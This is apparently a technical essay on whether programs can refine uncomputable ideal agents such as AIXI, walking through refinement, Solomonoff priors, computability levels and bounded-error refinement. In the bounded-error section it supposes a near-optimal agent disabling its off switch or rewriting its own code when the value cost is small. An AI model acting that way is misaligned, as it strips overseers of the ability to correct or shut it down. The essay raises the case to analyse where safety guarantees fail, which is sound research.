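# What it would mean for running code to refine an uncomputable ideal agent

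## What refinement is and what the ideal agents are

In software verification, a specification is a mathematical statement of the behaviours a system may show. A program refines a specification when the specification allows everything the program can do. Engineers care about refinement because anything they have proved about all the allowed behaviours also holds for the program.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. Marcus Hutter built on it in 2000 to define AIXI, an agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over a vast class of possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Both are defined precisely enough for researchers to prove theorems about them, but no program can compute either.

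Suppose one of these theorems is that an ideal agent, defined by a formula, never takes some harmful action in any environment of a certain class. A laboratory then runs a program that its engineers describe as an approximation of that agent. The theorem is about the formula, not the program, so someone has to state how the two are related and show that this relation rules out the harmful action for the program too. For ordinary software, that relation is refinement.

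### Refinement and slack

Suppose a building's heating controller reads the outdoor temperature once a minute and outputs a target room temperature in whole degrees. Its specification allows any target from 18 to 22, so for any given readings over three minutes there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 allowed sequences of targets. A program that always outputs 20 refines the specification because it produces one of these sequences whatever the readings. So does a program that outputs 21 in freezing weather and 19 otherwise. A program that outputs 20 except when the sensor reads below −30, where an arithmetic overflow turns the target into 200, does not refine the specification, even in a town that has never been that cold. Refinement requires the program's output to be allowed for every input, however unlikely.

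If an engineer proves from the specification alone that the pipes cannot freeze (say they are safe at any target of 15 or more), the result holds for both correct programs, and nobody has to look at their code. A statement carries over in this way if it is about individual runs and holds for every run the specification allows. Some other true statements about the specification do not carry over. For example, the specification allows the target to reach 22, but the target never reaches 22 in the program that always outputs 20.

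The range from 18 to 22 is the specification's slack. A specification that fixed the target at exactly 20 in every minute would admit only programs with identical outputs, and would rule out a safe controller that saves fuel at night. Slack lets the author of a specification leave open whatever does not matter, so different programs can settle it differently. But a wider range supports fewer theorems. For example, nobody can prove from "18 to 22" that the rooms ever reach 20.

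Compiler verification shows why engineers settled for inclusion of behaviours instead of equality. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy finds it too strong to require that compiled code behave exactly as its source program does. C leaves the order of evaluation open inside many expressions, and a compiler has to choose one. It may also delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses, removing a crash that the source would have had. Leroy therefore requires only that if the source program cannot crash in this way, then neither can the compiled code, and every behaviour of the compiled code is one that the source could have shown. The compiled code then meets every specification of observable behaviour that the source meets, so nobody has to repeat the proof for each specification.

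Runs can be endless, so comparing them whole is impractical. The usual technique, forward simulation, compares them step by step. We choose a relation between the program's states and the specification's states, and show that it holds at the start. We then show that whenever it holds and the program takes a step, the specification can take a step after which the relation holds again. By induction, every run of the program corresponds step by step to a run the specification allows. When the relation is a function from the program's states to the specification's, it is called a refinement mapping. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) studies these mappings.

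The method works on real software. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, gave a machine-checked proof that the 8,700 lines of C in an operating-system kernel refine an abstract specification of the kernel. That specification deliberately leaves some choices open. Its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or idle, while a more detailed specification requires round-robin scheduling with priorities. They proved that the C code refines the detailed specification and that the detailed specification refines the abstract one. Because refinement is transitive, the code also refines the abstract specification.

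A specification must also leave the implementation free to take extra steps. *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) starts with a clock that shows only hours, specified so that the hour changes at every step. A clock that also shows minutes violates this specification because its hour display stays the same for 59 steps in a row, even though the two clocks look the same when the minutes are covered. Lamport therefore lets the specification allow steps that change nothing visible, and adds a separate requirement that the clock keep advancing forever, since otherwise a stopped clock would qualify. The formula for the minute clock then logically implies the formula for the hour clock, which is what Lamport means by implementation. An agent's specification needs the same two provisions. It should allow the millions of instructions a computer executes between actions, because a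 definition like AIXI's has one action per cycle, and it should rule out a program that deliberates forever without acting.

Even a complete refinement proof rests on assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, extended the proof down to the binary, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. They also point out that such a proof shows that engineers implemented a system correctly, but leaves open whether it was the right system. Whoever claims that an ideal agent is safe has to answer that second question.

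### Histories, policies and value

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents the standard definitions of the ideal agents, which start from an agent interacting with an environment in cycles. In cycle t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the finite sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a function from histories to actions, or to probabilities π(a | h) over actions. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each next percept after a history and an action. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept.

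Under these definitions, the next percept may depend on the agent's first action, and an environment may contain traps, situations that no later action can undo. Much of practical reinforcement learning rules out both by assumption.

A program that reads a history and prints an action computes a policy. A specification for agents can therefore be a set of allowed policies, and a program refines the specification when its policy is in the set.

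To compare policies one needs a measure of success. The sum of all future rewards may be infinite, so the theory attaches to each cycle a discount weight γₜ, zero or positive, with a finite total. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from cycle t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h ]

where E is the expected value over the futures that π and ν generate together once h has happened. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The commonest choice is geometric discounting, γₜ = γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 cycles hold 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so whatever happens later can change the value by at most 0.01.

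A policy is optimal in ν if it attains the highest possible value after every history, and epsilon-optimal if its value is within epsilon of the highest after every history. With bounded rewards and finitely many actions and percepts, an optimal policy exists. There may be several, because two actions can tie for the highest value.

### A mixture of two hypotheses

All this presupposes a known environment. An agent that does not know its environment can use a Bayesian mixture ξ, which is a weighted average of the candidates:

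ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν, summed over the candidate environments ν

The weights w(ν) are the agent's prior probabilities. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each w(ν) by the probability that environment ν assigned to that percept, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

In a small example, the agent has two levers and only two candidate environments, A and B. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. In A, the left lever gives 1 with probability 3/4 and the right with probability 1/4. In B, these probabilities are swapped. If the shortest program for A is one bit shorter than the shortest for B, and each extra bit halves the weight, the prior is 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B. Before any pull, the left lever gives 1 with probability 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/4 = 7/12. If the agent pulls left and gets 0, the weight on A goes from 2/3 to 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/6, and the weight on B goes from 1/3 to 1/3 · 3/4 = 1/4. Rescaled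 to sum to 1, the weights are 2/5 on A and 3/5 on B.

| History | Weight on A | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | 5/12 ≈ 0.42 |
| Left, reward 1 | 6/7 | 19/28 ≈ 0.68 | 9/28 ≈ 0.32 |
| Left, reward 0 | 2/5 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 11/20 = 0.55 |

Suppose the agent has two pulls, and the second has half the discount weight of the first. The best policy pulls left first, then stays with left after a reward and switches to right after a failure. Its second pull is rewarded with probability 7/12 · 19/28 + 5/12 · 11/20 = 5/8, so the policy's value is (7/12 + 1/2 · 5/8) / (3/2) = 43/72, or about 0.597. The best policy that pulls right first has value 35/72, or about 0.486.

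A policy that always pulls left has a value of 7/12 at the start, about 0.583, which is only 0.014 below the optimum. But after a failed first pull, it is worth 0.45 when 0.55 is attainable. A tester who checked only the starting value would pass the policy as optimal to within 0.05, but it doesn't meet the definition, which covers all histories, including unlucky ones. Leike points out that, in general, near-optimality at the start does not guarantee near-optimality later. This matters for safety because the most concerning histories may be the ones that contribute little to an average.

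### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

Solomonoff's idea was to mix over everything a computer could generate. Take a universal machine, one that can run any program, and let it read its program bit by bit and write its output symbol by symbol, never erasing what it has written. Feed it coin flips in place of a program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

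M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and each program counts only up to the last bit the machine needs to print x. A given 10-bit program has probability 1/1024, and a given 20-bit program has probability less than one in a million. Strings with short explanations therefore get most of the weight, but every explanation gets some. The predicted probability that the symbol a comes next after x is M(xa)/M(x).

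M is also a Bayesian mixture, like the one over two levers but with infinitely many hypotheses. Its weights fall off as 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that identifies the hypothesis ν. Whichever hypothesis in the class is true, M(x) is at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the true hypothesis gives x, for every string x. Theorists call this property dominance, and most of what they can prove about Solomonoff induction comes from it.

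AIXI carries the construction over to environments that respond to actions. The programs now receive the agent's actions as a second input and print percepts, and ξ is the corresponding mixture. AIXI is a policy that maximises V(π, ξ, h) after every history h. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes out in a single line the simplest version, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles and no discounting. The action in cycle k is the aₖ that attains the first maximum in

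max over aₖ, Σ over eₖ, … max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum runs over the programs q that print exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ when they receive the actions a₁…aₘ. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that would produce a given lifetime of percepts. Those percepts include the ones the agent has already received, so a program that gets the past wrong contributes nothing, and this is all that learning amounts to in the formula. The bracket holds the reward still to come in that lifetime. The alternating sums and maxima then work back from cycle m to the present, averaging over what the agent cannot control and maximising over what it can. It is the two-lever calculation with every program in place of A and B.

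The name AIXI covers more than one policy, because actions can tie for the highest value and because programs have different lengths on different universal machines. Once the machine is fixed, AIXI read as a specification leaves an implementation almost no freedom. After each history, it allows only the actions with the highest value. In the two-lever case, it allows left as the first pull and forbids right. Requiring only epsilon-optimality would leave more freedom, depending on the size of epsilon. Whether AIXI should be read as something to implement is disputed; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, for one, treats it as a formal model and far from a blueprint.

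### Programs that stop producing output

The Solomonoff prior is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more. Imagine a program that prints 0 and then reads two coin flips. On two of the four outcomes it prints another 0, on one it prints 1, and on the last it enters an endless loop. The probability that its output begins with 0 is 1. The probability that it begins with 00 is 1/2, and that it begins with 01 is 1/4. A quarter has gone missing. An assignment with gaps of this kind is a semimeasure, and its defining condition is an inequality where a probability distribution has an equation:

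ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa), summed over the possible next symbols a

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the gap at x is the probability that the output stops right after x.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the defective programs cannot be left out of the mixture. A computer can list all the programs, but no algorithm can determine which of them define proper probability distributions. A mixture over the whole list therefore includes the defective ones and inherits their gaps.

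There is more than one way to interpret the missing probability, and the choice can reverse an agent's behaviour. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always earns a reward of 1, while action 2 earns 2 but brings a one-half chance that the percepts stop in that cycle. With discount weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. That calculation treats the end of the percepts as the end of all reward, in effect as death. Another common practice, Solomonoff normalisation, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. In this environment it makes the next percept certain, so always taking action 2 is worth 2. Whether the cautious action is better therefore depends on the convention, and a safety theorem about such an agent has to specify the convention to have a definite meaning. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong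 argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

They suggest that we can equally well read a gap as ignorance, which gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In the coin-flip program, the missing quarter could be split between 0 and 1 in any proportion, so the probability that 0 comes next could be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4.

Each hypothesis of an infra-Bayesian agent is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value over the set. Infra-Bayesian agents are meant to work without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

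### Three levels of computability

The terms "computable" and "uncomputable" are too coarse to describe how close a program can come to one of these ideals. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a finer scale from mathematical logic, and three of its levels matter most here. The halting problem illustrates all three. Let H(p) be 1 if program p eventually halts and 0 if it runs for ever.

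A function is computable if some program can take any input and any error margin above zero, and halt with an answer within that margin. H, which is 1 for programs that halt and 0 for programs that don't, is not computable. Suppose a program D always computed H correctly. We could write a second program that runs D on the second program's own text, loops forever if D outputs 1, and halts if D outputs 0. D would be wrong about the second program, so D cannot exist.

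H is nevertheless lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce a series of answers that never decrease and that converge to the true value. For increasing values of k, the program runs p for k steps and answers 1 if p has halted and 0 otherwise. An answer of 1 is final, but an answer of 0 may still change because p might halt at the next step.

The weakest of the three levels is limit computability, where the successive answers converge but may move both up and down. An example is the question of whether exactly one of two programs halts. Running both for k steps gives an answer that, as k grows, can start at 0, rise to 1 when one program halts, and drop to 0 when the other does. The answer converges because it changes at most twice. No procedure whose answers only rise could replace this one. If it could, we could pair any program p with a program known to halt, and an answer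 of 1 would confirm that p runs forever. Running p alongside this procedure would then decide whether p halts, which no program can do for every p.

The Solomonoff prior M(x) is lower semicomputable. A computer can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a new program p prints x. The approximation to the prediction M(xa)/M(x) can rise or fall, because the numerator and denominator grow at different rates. Suppose the totals so far are 0.10 for xa and 0.20 for x, a ratio of 0.5. A newly found program that prints x and then some other symbol might raise the total for x to 0.25 and lower the ratio to 0.4, and another that prints xa might raise the ratio again. The prediction is limit computable, as Leike and Hutter note.

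Leike and Hutter describe a program that computes something in the limit as an anytime algorithm. You can stop it at any time and take its current answer, which will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but nothing in the run shows whether it has. For a policy, whose outputs are actions, convergence means that the provisional action eventually stops changing. Leike and Hutter propose that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, arguing that an ordinary program cannot even approach one that isn't.

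## Why no program refines these agents exactly

A program that refines AIXI need not compute the values in AIXI's definition. After every history it only has to output an action that the definition allows. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, write the definition in just this form:

π(h) ∈ argmax over a of V*(ξ, h, a)

Here V*(ξ, h, a) is the highest value any policy can reach in the mixture ξ if it takes action a after history h, and π(h) may be any action that maximizes this value. The question of refinement is therefore whether some computable function picks such an action after every history.

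A program can refine a specification that is itself uncomputable. Suppose a specification always allows the agent to wait, and allows it to move after n cycles only if the n-th program on some list halts. No program can work out the set of allowed actions in every case, but a program that always waits refines the specification. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a similar example about the values of policies, in which an agent can reveal a hidden bit or wait. Some policies wait until a given program halts before revealing the bit. The value of such a policy depends on whether the program halts, so no algorithm can evaluate every computable policy. But a policy that reveals the bit at once takes one line of code, and the result does not rule out an algorithm that selects a good policy.

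To prove that no program refines AIXI exactly, one has to show that every computable policy eventually takes an action that AIXI's definition forbids. The uncomputability of the Solomonoff prior is not enough to prove this.

### The proof for AIXI

Leike and Hutter proved this for every universal machine. Suppose, for contradiction, that a program computes a policy π that is optimal in ξ after every history. We use π to define an environment μ in which the agent observes only its reward. The reward is 0 until the agent first takes an action that π would not have taken, and it is 1 in that cycle and every later one.

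This environment is computable, because a program can calculate each reward by running π on the history and comparing the actions. The mixture therefore includes μ, with a prior weight w(μ) above zero.

When π acts in μ, it receives reward 0 in every cycle. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's, a policy's value in the mixture approaches its value in the true environment as the history generated by the policy and that environment grows. Here the true value is 0, so after some history h the value V(π, ξ, h) is below w(μ).

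Consider a policy that deviates from π after h. Every percept in h had probability 1 under μ, so Bayes' rule has never lowered μ's weight, which is still at least w(μ). Deviating is worth 1 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment. Its value in the mixture is therefore at least w(μ). Since π is supposed to be optimal, no policy can beat it, and we get

w(μ) > V(π, ξ, h) ≥ V(deviate, ξ, h) ≥ w(μ)

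which is impossible. No such program exists.

A simplified mixture illustrates the mechanism. It gives μ a weight of 1/100 and a rival environment the other 99/100. In the rival, matching π earns a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 in each cycle, and a single deviation ends all reward. At the start, following π for ever is worth 0.99 · 1/2 = 0.495 and deviating is worth 0.01. Each reward of 0 halves the rival's weight relative to μ's. After six zeros in a row, following π for ever is worth 0.495/64 ≈ 0.008 and deviating is still worth 0.01, up to a rescaling of the weights that changes both values equally. Following π for ever is therefore no longer optimal.

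The proof needs μ to have a positive weight, which is true on every universal machine. It assumes nothing about how π breaks ties, so it rules out every selection. Randomising doesn't help either. If a computable policy that randomised were optimal, every action it gave a positive probability would have to be optimal. At each step, a second program could compute those probabilities until it found one that was clearly above zero, then take that action with certainty. This program would be a computable, deterministic optimal policy, which the proof has already ruled out.

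The one exception is an agent whose lifetime is fixed in advance. With two actions, two possible percepts and a lifetime of three cycles, there are only 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories after which the agent has to act, so there are 2²¹, or about two million, possible tables of actions. At least one table is optimal, and a program that looks up its actions in that table refines AIXI for that lifetime. Leike and Hutter therefore treat finite-lifetime AIXI as a function that takes the lifetime as an input. No program computes this function, even though an optimal table exists for every lifetime.

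### The older argument about prediction

The same trick had already appeared in the philosophy of science in 1963, when Hilary Putnam used it against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam asked for a method that is computable and learns any computable pattern, in the sense that the probability it gives to the next instance eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there. He proved that no assignment of probabilities can do both. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) analyses his argument.

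Given any computable predictor, we can write a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we compute the probability the predictor gives to a 1, then write 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. For example, after n symbols containing k ones, Laplace's rule gives the next symbol a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Its first prediction is 1/2, so we write 1. Its next is 2/3, so we write 0. Then come 1/2 and 3/5, so we write 1 and 0. The sequence is the simple alternation 1010…, yet Laplace's rule never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. A better predictor would learn this alternation, but the same procedure would then produce a different sequence that defeats it.

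Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, apply the recipe to the Solomonoff prior M. If M were computable, a program could generate a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which M gives probability at most 1/2. M would then give the first t symbols together a probability of at most 2^(−t). But dominance requires this probability to be at least w, the positive weight of the hypothesis that generates the sequence, however large t is. If w = 2^(−20), the two bounds contradict each other from the 21st symbol on.

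Putnam blamed Carnap's use of probabilities and proposed an alternative method. Scientists suggest hypotheses over time, and the method uses the earliest one that still fits the data. It will settle on any true computable hypothesis, provided that somebody suggests it. Sterkenburg, drawing on earlier work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, replies that the difficulty lies in this proviso. No program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, so any computable list of them leaves some out. The same limit applies to a Bayesian mixture over a list of hypotheses. I find this reply convincing only against Putnam's diagnosis. It strengthens the impossibility itself, which now covers methods of every kind.

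*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines the most promising way out, which is to require only lower semicomputability instead of computability. M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure and dominates all the others, so this class has a universal member. But a predictor has to output the ratio M(xa)/M(x), which is not lower semicomputable. If it were, a program could write 1s until the rising approximation to the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then write a 0, and start again. The approximation would pass 1/2 every time, because M learns any sequence that ends in 1s forever. The program would produce a computable sequence in which infinitely many 0s have a predicted probability below 1/2, contradicting the result that M learns every computable sequence.

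Switching to limit-computable predictors doesn't help either. Putnam's argument applies to machines with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether a program halts, and Sterkenburg notes that it can be repeated at every higher level. A running predictor also has to stop approximating and output a number. If a program decides when the approximation is good enough, the result is a computable predictor, which fails to predict some computable sequence.

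The conflict extends beyond Solomonoff's mixture. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities over sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. If every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. Probabilities based on provability instead of truth are definable but still uncomputable.

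### Halting, ties and histories that never end

Suppose an agent already knows its environment, the environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, and the discount weights are computable too. A program can then calculate the value of each action to any precision by looking far enough ahead that the remaining discount weight is negligible. AIXI has to learn its environment, so its values depend on which programs will go on to print which percepts. Because of the halting problem, these values have no such error bound.

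Ties still prevent exact refinement. If two actions are worth 0.45 and 0.55, calculating each value to within 0.01 is enough to choose correctly. If both are worth exactly 0.5, no finite precision shows that they are equal. The definition allows either action in a tie, but a program that picks one without establishing that there is a tie can choose wrongly, because the other may be slightly better.

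Suppose an environment shows the agent the text of a program p and then lets it pull one of two levers once. Each lever pays 1 with probability 1/2, unless p halts and prints 0 or 1. If p halts after s steps, printing 0 raises the left lever's probability to 1/2 + 2^(−s), and printing 1 raises the right lever's probability to the same value. These probabilities are computable, because running p for n steps determines them to within 2^(−n). Yet no program F picks a best lever for every p. We can write a p that runs F on p's own text, prints 1 if F picks left, and prints 0 if F picks right. Whichever lever F picks, the other one is better. A program can therefore fail to choose a best action even in a known, computable environment.

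A fixed tie-breaking rule can make an optimal policy harder to compute. In an environment that Leike and Hutter construct, action β gives reward 1 in every later cycle, and action α does the same if each of infinitely many programs halts. An optimal policy that prefers α in ties takes α exactly when they all halt, so computing its choice requires solving a problem harder than the halting problem. But if the specification allows either tied action, a program that always takes β is optimal, so the difficulty comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule. The proof that AIXI is uncomputable doesn't involve ties, since deviating is strictly better there.

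The remaining source is Hutter's original definition of value over an infinite horizon. That definition adds up the rewards of the first m cycles, weights the sum by the probability that percepts continue through cycle m, and lets m grow. Rewards therefore count only in histories that never end. Suppose α gives a reward of 1, after which the percepts stop, while β gives a reward of 0.01 and the percepts continue forever with no further reward. The original definition gives α a value of zero and prefers β. Applying it requires knowing which histories go on forever, and no finite run can confirm that. Leike and Hutter's recursive value function avoids the problem by counting every reward received.

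Their classification puts these difficulties on a single scale. Each entry below is an upper bound on the difficulty of at least one policy of the stated kind.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Epsilon-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | Limit computable with a stronger oracle | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

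The stronger oracle answers halting questions about programs that themselves use a halting oracle. Moving down a row adds one level. Requiring exact optimality instead of epsilon-optimality also adds one, because of ties. The lower bounds are less complete. AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine, as proved above, but the sharper results hold only for specially built machines. On some of these, the version of AIXI in the last row is not even limit computable. For that version, Leike and Hutter left open whether ties occur infinitely often. If there were only finitely many, a finite table could settle them and the upper bound would drop.

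### What would have to be relaxed

In terms of selection, relaxing the specification means enlarging the set of allowed policies until it contains a computable one. The premises of the proof for AIXI may be good places to look for such a relaxation, since the proof breaks down if any of them fails.

The proof assumes that the specification requires exact optimality. It guarantees a shortfall of only about w(μ), and the shortest program for μ is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the program for π. For a program of a million bits, the guaranteed shortfall could be as small as roughly 2^(−1,000,000). The proof therefore doesn't rule out a program meeting a specification that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, although Leike and Hutter have another argument, which shows that on some universal machines no program can meet even a fixed tolerance.

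The proof also requires optimality after every history, and π fails this requirement after a long run of zero reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes how, for a suitably bad choice of universal prior, AIXI follows a given policy for as long as that policy's value in the true environment is not too small. A program could then agree with AIXI on all those histories. This agreement shows little, because the prior was chosen to fit the policy and the agreement ends when the agent is doing badly.

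A narrower mixture would also block the proof. Calculating a reward in μ means running π, so μ takes at least as much computation as π. If the mixture contains only environments that need less computation than π, it excludes μ, and an optimal policy may be computable. But the agent then has no performance guarantee in μ, where it can receive zero reward forever. Sterkenburg similarly argues that every computable prediction method relies on restrictive assumptions, so its designers should work out which situations those assumptions suit.

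A program could instead keep revising its answer forever. With the recursive value function, this yields an epsilon-optimal policy in the limit, but an agent in use must act before reaching the limit.

The last option is to specify a property that many policies share, rather than an optimal policy. One such property is low regret, which means earning nearly as much reward as some benchmark. The benchmark and the class of environments must be chosen carefully, because no deterministic program has low regret against the best policy in every computable environment. Every deterministic program earns nothing in its own μ, where a policy that deviates from it in the first cycle earns the maximum.

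## Refinement up to a bounded error

Bounded-error refinement is the most direct way to enlarge AIXI's set of allowed policies. It lets an implementation depart from the specification by a small, stated amount in a stated measure. The choice of measure matters at least as much as the amount, because a program that is close to an ideal agent in the value it achieves, the probabilities of its actions or its predictions may not be close in the other two.

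### Three measures of error

Write V*(ξ, h) for the highest value any policy can reach in the mixture ξ after history h. The error in value of a policy π is its shortfall,

V*(ξ, h) − V(π, ξ, h)

and π is epsilon-optimal if the shortfall is below ε after every history.

The error in action probabilities is the largest difference between the probabilities that π and the ideal policy π* give to any set of actions after h. With only two actions, it is the difference in the probability of either one. It is 0 if the policies give every action the same probability, and 1 if no action has positive probability under both.

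The error in predictions is the largest difference between the program's probability for the next percept and the ideal's probability, ξ(e | h, a). It applies only to programs that make predictions.

Small examples show that a program can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In each, the agent knows its environment, which takes the place of ξ. Suppose that two actions are worth 0.800 and 0.795, and that the second disables the agent's off switch. The ideal agent takes the first. A program that takes the second and acts optimally afterwards has a shortfall of 0.005, so a specification with ε = 0.01 allows both. But the program's error in action probabilities is 1, because it is certain to take an action that the ideal agent never takes. Narrow margins are likely in cases like this, because disabling a switch that people rarely press hardly changes the expected reward.

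An epsilon-optimal policy must take an action that lowers the value by g with probability below ε/g. For example, if ε = 0.01 and disabling a switch lowers the value by 0.2, the policy must disable it with probability below 5 per cent, and a deterministic epsilon-optimal program cannot disable it at all. So a theorem that the ideal agent never takes some action also holds for every deterministic epsilon-optimal program if the action lowers the value by at least ε. If the action lowers the value by less, the theorem may fail for such programs, whether the action is disabling a switch or rewriting the agent's own code.

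Now suppose that one lever pays 1 in every cycle, and another pays nothing and ends all later reward. The ideal agent always pulls the first lever, while a program pulls the wrong one with probability 1/1000 in each cycle. With a discount factor of 0.999, the program's value is about 0.50, compared with 1 for the ideal. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would be 0.99, because the distant cycles, by which the program has probably pulled the wrong lever, would count for little.

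Predictions can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an agent must choose once between two machines. Machine A gives a reward of 0.6 in every cycle. Machine B gives a reward of 1 in every cycle until it breaks down for good, which has a 1/1000 chance of happening in each cycle. With a discount factor of 0.999, the normalized value of B is about 0.50, compared with 0.6 for A. A program that assigns probability 0 to a breakdown is never off by more than 1/1000 in its probabilities for the next percept. But it calculates B's value as 1, chooses B, and gets about 0.10 less value than it would from A.

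| Program | Error in value | Error in action probabilities | Error in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the off switch | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Occasionally pulls the wrong lever | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ignores breakdowns | 0.10 | 1 | 0.001 |

### Slack in value does not make AIXI computable

Leike and Hutter proved that, for some universal machines, no program can be epsilon-optimal even at a tolerance as large as 1/9. They first proved this for agents with a finite lifetime, and a later version covers discounted rewards. The proof constructs an environment in which choosing well requires solving the halting problem, and then a universal machine that gives this environment a large weight.

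The environment ν behaves exactly like the mixture ξ until the observations form a row of ones followed by a zero. The number of ones identifies a program p. The agent then chooses between actions α and β. Action α gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. Action β gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if p halts. If p never halts, no further percept arrives, which counts as a value of 0. ν is lower semicomputable because a program for ν can run p first and print the next percept only if p halts.

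The new mixture is ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + 1/8 · ξ. It still contains every environment that ξ contained, so it is also universal. Because ν and ξ give the signal the same probability, seeing it does not change their relative weights. If p halts, β is better than α by 1/2 in ν, and if p runs forever, α is better by 1/2. The weight of 1/2 on ν turns this into a difference of 1/4. The old mixture may favour the other action, but values lie between 0 and 1, so at a weight of 1/8 it can offset at most 1/8. The better action therefore leads by at least

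1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8

in the new mixture. The two weights add up to only 5/8, and rescaling them to 1 would increase the lead to 1/5, so 1/8 is a safe lower bound.

Since 1/9 is less than the better action's lead of 1/8, a deterministic 1/9-optimal policy must take the better action, and its choice shows whether p halts. No program can choose correctly for every p. A program that randomises needs a slightly stricter tolerance, because flipping a coin loses only half the lead. At a tolerance of 1/16, the better action must have a probability above 1/2, so a second program could compute the probabilities and determine whether p halts.

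The machine is artificial and gives ν four times the weight of the whole original mixture. On a machine where ν needs a long program, ν has a tiny weight, so the argument rules out only tiny tolerances.

### How small a program's error can be

The proof that AIXI is uncomputable also gives a bound for every universal machine when applied to an epsilon-optimal program. This derivation is new here, but it uses ingredients from Leike and Hutter. Let a deterministic program compute a policy π that is epsilon-optimal in ξ, and let μ again be the environment that rewards only deviating from π. As before, when π acts in μ, its value in the mixture approaches 0, while the value of deviating stays at least the prior weight w(μ). If w(μ) were greater than ε, π would eventually fall short of the optimal value by more than ε, so w(μ) ≤ ε.

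Let K(π) be the length in bits of the shortest program for π. The shortest program for μ is longer by at most a fixed number of bits, so for some constant c that depends on the universal machine but not on π or ε,

2^(−K(π) − c) ≤ w(μ) ≤ ε, so K(π) ≥ log₂(1/ε) − c

A program with an error of 2^(−10,000) would need at least 10,000 − c bits. At ε = 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, which is surely less than c, so the bound rules out no program at tolerances that engineers would care about. It does show that each program has a smallest possible error above zero. More running time doesn't lower that error if the program still computes the same policy.

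Combining μ with the signal from the 1/9 proof also rules out a series of longer and longer programs whose errors approach zero. Let a new environment ρ behave like ξ until the observations form a row of n ones followed by a zero. From then on, ρ gives reward 0 while the agent acts as the n-th program on a list of all programs would, and reward 1 in every cycle after a deviation. ρ is a single environment with one weight, w(ρ), which the signal does not change. For any deterministic program, we can send its number, let it act, and wait until its value in the mixture is close to 0. Deviating then has a value of at least w(ρ). So no deterministic program, however long, is ε-optimal for any ε below w(ρ).

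Every universal machine therefore has a positive tolerance that no deterministic program can meet. This tolerance may be extremely small, because a program for ρ has to include a procedure for approximating ξ. If the shortest such program has 1,000 bits, the tolerance is around 2^(−1,000). Neither derivation rules out a 0.01-optimal program on an ordinary universal machine.

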